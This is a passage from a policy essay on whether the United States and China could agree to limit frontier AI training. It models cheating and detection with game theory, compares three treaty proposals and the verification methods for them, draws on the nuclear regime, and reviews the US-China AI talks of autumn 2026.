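The United States would have to regulate its own developers before it could credibly ask other countries to regulate theirs. Under Trump it has moved in the opposite direction. Discussing the AI Opportunity Statement, Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The countries that signed the statement would have to reconsider that position to join O'Keefe's club.

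Members would also have to agree on what counts as adequate regulation. Inspectors can count a data centre's chips, but judging whether a government supervises AI developers well is much harder. FATF's evaluators face the same problem when they assess how governments supervise banks. If the club set an easy standard to attract members, it would be as shallow as Pax Silica.

Chinese technology weakens the penalty for staying out. A government that could not buy American chips might buy Huawei's, or run one of the many Chinese models that anyone can download. These are still worse than the best American products, so exclusion would hurt, but it will hurt less if the gap narrows. The threat of exclusion would have the least effect on China, which is already subject to American export controls.

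## Proposed treaties that would bind the United States and China

The threat of losing American chips puts little pressure on China to join an agreement limiting the most powerful AI models, but such an agreement would achieve little unless both China and the United States took part. Each government would risk restraining itself while its rival secretly continued, so before joining, it would want to be confident that it could detect cheating in time to respond.

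### Two rivals and a secret training run

An example with invented numbers shows how much confidence the two countries would need. Two states agree not to train models above a certain size. If both keep the agreement, each gets 6. If both race openly, each gets 2, because better AI also brings greater risks. If one cheats and gains a head start, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other state resumes its own training and both get 2.

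Let p be the chance that inspectors catch a violation in time. A cheat can then expect 10(1 − p) + 2p, or 10 − 8p. Keeping the agreement is worth 6, so cheating doesn't pay if p is at least one half. If the head start is worth T instead of 10, the condition becomes

p ≥ (T − 6) ÷ (T − 2).

The table also shows the chance of detection needed if a caught cheat suffers an extra penalty of 8. The last column shows how many months the secret run would have to last for inspectors to reach the chance in the second column, assuming no penalty and a 20 percent chance of detection each month.

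| Value of the head start | Detection chance needed | Chance needed with a penalty of 8 | Months the run must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| 18 | 75% | 50% | 7 |
| 42 | 90% | 75% | 11 |

A treaty can fail even if inspections don't get worse, because faster training gives inspectors less time to detect a violation. Inspectors would have a 79 percent chance of catching a seven-month training run, but only a 49 percent chance if better training methods shortened it to three months. Penalties would help deter violations, but few countries could impose heavy ones on the United States or China without hurting themselves.

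A higher chance of detection also reassures a state that would rather comply. With a head start worth 10 and a detection chance of exactly 50 percent, a state does better to cheat if it has any suspicion that its rival is cheating. At 75 percent, it does better to comply unless it thinks the rival is more than 80 percent likely to be cheating. False alarms weaken the incentive to comply. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state one time in ten and the agreement then collapsed, compliance would be worth only 5.6, and the detection chance needed to deter cheating would rise to 55 percent.

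Nobody knows the real value of a head start. People who expect AI to speed up its own development would value it very highly, while those who expect rivals to copy each advance within months would value it less. Trump has said he would accept guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). That position corresponds to the payoff of 0 in the example.

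### Three proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own AI developers, and the organization would check whether that regulation met international standards. Members could refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries AI chips. Members could lose their own certification for not enforcing these restrictions. The proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and from the UN's civil aviation agency, which audits how well governments supervise airlines.

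Governments would accept oversight by their own regulators more easily than foreign inspectors in their data centres. But the United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulator to report accurately on its own companies. The import ban would also be hard to apply, because customs officers can't see whether a factory used AI to design a washing machine. Using it against China would be very expensive because so much of the world's manufacturing takes place there. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a military programme could continue.

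Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Pause Button" with three parts: technical limits built into chips, records that track each chip from factory to user, and laws that control who may make, sell and use chips. One technical limit would stop a chip after a set number of operations. Another, offline licensing, would require a chip to receive a new authorisation from time to time to keep working.

Under licensing, a host state would need the issuer's continuing consent to use its chips, so it would remain under pressure after they arrived. But neither Washington nor Beijing would willingly run its data centres on licences that the other could withhold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that shutting down chips by withholding licences should require several parties' approval.

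In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published the strictest of the three plans, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in facilities open to inspection. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

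The limit on clusters is so low because the computing power of small clusters adds up. Sixteen H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 1,000 would take less than 12 days.

| | Jurisdictional certification | Pause Button | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Enough large markets and chip suppliers to make exclusion hurt | States that control chip production and large data centres | The United States and China first, then others |
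| What brings them in | Access to members' markets and to chips | Access to chips, and fear of uncontrolled AI | Fear of superintelligence, with current AI uses still allowed |
| What happens to holdouts | Import bans and loss of chips | Export controls and limits built into chips | Sanctions, with sabotage or military force as a last resort |

The MIRI draft is the only one of the three built around the two main rivals, the United States and China. It would also place the greatest demands on them, and it relies heavily on both governments sharing its view of the danger. Its threat of force is plausible against a small state building a large cluster. Using force against either of the two rivals would risk a war between nuclear powers, so the agreement depends on both choosing to stay in it.

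Looser export controls could be another inducement for both governments. Baker and colleagues suggest that officials could replace some blanket export bans with conditions on use if they could verify how buyers use exported chips. Chinese companies would get better chips, and American companies would recover some of their lost sales. That kind of verification is still far off, since BIS relies on Chinese buyers to describe their own checks under the H200 licences.

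### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the declared computing produce the model the developer says it did?
- Does that model pass the agreed tests?
- Do the declared uses account for everything the known data centres did?
- Are there any hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips?

They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four.

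| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their work | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
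| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The last three layers need little new technology. The first three will probably remain easy to get around until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty hardware tools and similarly finds that those a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature.

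One design for such a meter spreads thousands of tiny blocks across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. A cheaper option uses the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips, but the chips' owners could tamper with the counters through the built-in software.

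Some cruder methods work now, such as checking the billing records that cloud providers already keep. In tests where customers were not trying to hide anything, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Electricity use can reveal large data centres, and infrared images can show the heat from undeclared ones. Neither can reliably distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detection based on power use.

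Baker and colleagues study violations that involve thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ operations, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible initial ceiling. The MIRI limit is ten times lower, so a violation could be over before the next monthly inspection. The MIRI plan therefore depends heavily on finding and registering nearly every chip.

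*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Inspectors could fit some network taps and sensors to existing chips, which would probably be quicker. Baker and colleagues note that the September 2001 attacks and the Cuban missile crisis led to deep cooperation fairly quickly. A similar shock could create the will for a treaty years before the equipment was ready, which is a good reason to pay for the research now.

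### Host states that do not sign

A treaty gives inspectors no right to enter a data centre in a country that has not signed it. If a Chinese or American developer rented 5,000 chips in such a country, inspectors in the developer's home country would find nothing, and the host would not have violated the treaty.

Treaty members could still monitor a country's data centres from outside. Satellites can look for new buildings and waste heat, intelligence agencies can track spending and staff, and a chip registry can show what suppliers delivered. If the chips needed regular licences, members could also refuse to renew the licences. These methods are better at finding large data centres than at showing what runs inside them, so members would often have to act on suspicion.

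A simpler rule would make each member answerable for computing that its companies rent abroad. Inspectors at home would still have access to the developer's records, payments and employees. The American remote access rule of November 2026 instead makes chip sellers and data-centre operators identify their customers. A treaty would need both approaches, because a developer could set up a foreign company and rent through it. Suppliers could also sell large numbers of chips only to states that accept inspection, but that would require China's agreement once Chinese companies have competitive chips to export.

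### The nuclear comparison

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the nuclear regime as a model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes with help from other states, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

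Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan did not, and they built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members have also cheated. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with a stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but states can choose whether to accept it.

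India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for sales. The Soviet Union was a founding member because, despite their rivalry, Moscow and Washington both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. But in 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its usual requirement that a buyer open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India, a large and friendly holdout, thus gained much of the benefit of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty without signing it.

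A suppliers' group could also work for chips if the United States and China both feared what third countries might do with them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a poorer model for limits on the leading AI countries, because it let five nuclear powers keep their weapons. MIRI's draft treaty would ask the countries with the most advanced AI to stop first.

Inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA aims to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, enough for a bomb, goes missing. With 1,000 H100s, a developer could reach the MIRI limit in less than half that time. Uranium and plutonium have few legitimate uses outside reactors and weapons, whereas the same chips can run a hospital's software and then a forbidden training run.

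### Objections

#### Neither side will let inspectors in

A data centre may hold a company's most valuable secrets, military projects and millions of people's private data. The United States and China would each suspect the other's inspectors of looking for all three. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets or concentrate power. They propose verifying only very large uses of compute, and relying on devices that both sides have examined and that would confirm compliance without revealing the model or its data.

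Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The devices do not have to be unbreakable, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends aiming for equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it, as IAEA seals do. If a state refused access, members could treat the refusal itself as a violation.

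This reply works better for future equipment than for the methods available today. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on employees being able to speak safely, which is probably much harder in China than in the United States. An early treaty that relied on these methods could therefore expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones, which would make it hard to win support for the treaty in Washington.

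#### Compute is losing its grip

A limit on training works only if powerful models need a lot of training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways around such a limit. A trained model can try a problem many times or reason for longer. Developers can give a modest model tools, memory and the ability to act as an agent. They can also compress abilities into small models that run on consumer hardware. In Ansari's example, a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model did more computation each time someone used it. That training run would fit under a ceiling of 10²⁵ and just within the MIRI limit.

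Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold regularly and lower it when a new model matches an older one with less compute. This would help, but each reduction would subject more ordinary users to inspection and shorten the time needed to complete a violation. The MIRI draft would ban some research to slow these efficiency gains. Compliance with that ban would be harder to verify than compliance with limits on training, because a few people with modest computers can do much of the research.

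Using models on a large scale also takes many chips, so a treaty could cover use as well as training. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 tools for governing use already have a commercial basis, but that none is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself, which is the kind of adversary a treaty between rivals would have to constrain.

Open weights are a harder problem because anyone can copy a published model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and no treaty can recall the copies. Members could agree not to publish more powerful models, though this would probably hurt Chinese companies more, since several of them have built their reputations on open releases. Limits on compute would still constrain the next generation of models, because developers need large clusters to train them. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are a useful first filter but insufficient alone,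 which seems about right.

#### China will make its own chips

The more chips China makes, the less it has to fear from losing foreign ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, and was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's controls, and Beijing's import limits also held down orders. Still, SMIC's high share of faulty chips and the price of smuggled servers suggest that China is still behind.

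The objection is strongest against plans that expect to force China to join by withholding chips. It is weaker against a treaty that China joins because it fears American AI, or accidents with its own. Inspectors would then have Chinese factories to check too, and these should be hard to hide as long as they are few and large. China could also bargain as a supplier, as the Soviet Union did in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But China is still catching up and may see a freeze as a way to keep it in second place, so it would probably want better access to chips in return.

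### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks, though not about limiting compute. They held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They could not agree on what to call the subject. The White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government used "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

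The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help a later treaty, since inspectors can't apply a common test until both governments agree on one. The exchange would also be a small commitment, because neither side would have to delay a model that failed.

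Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what counted as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Older hotlines are a discouraging precedent. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001. The defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too long if an AI agent is breaking into computers in the other country.

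Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, according to the Chinese account quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or which operations count as major. Both armies presumably want their commanders to stay in control anyway, so the agreement is shallow by the measure of Downs and colleagues unless the governments later add definitions and checks.

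CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned chips. In a Fox News interview that week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He did not ask for inspections or limits in return. If China expects to get better chips by waiting, it has less reason to accept either.

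Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, again as part of the trade talks. Neither government seems to have published any results. The connection to trade gives the dialogue senior officials and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt it. China left the defence telephone link unused during the dispute over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again during the balloon incident of 2023.
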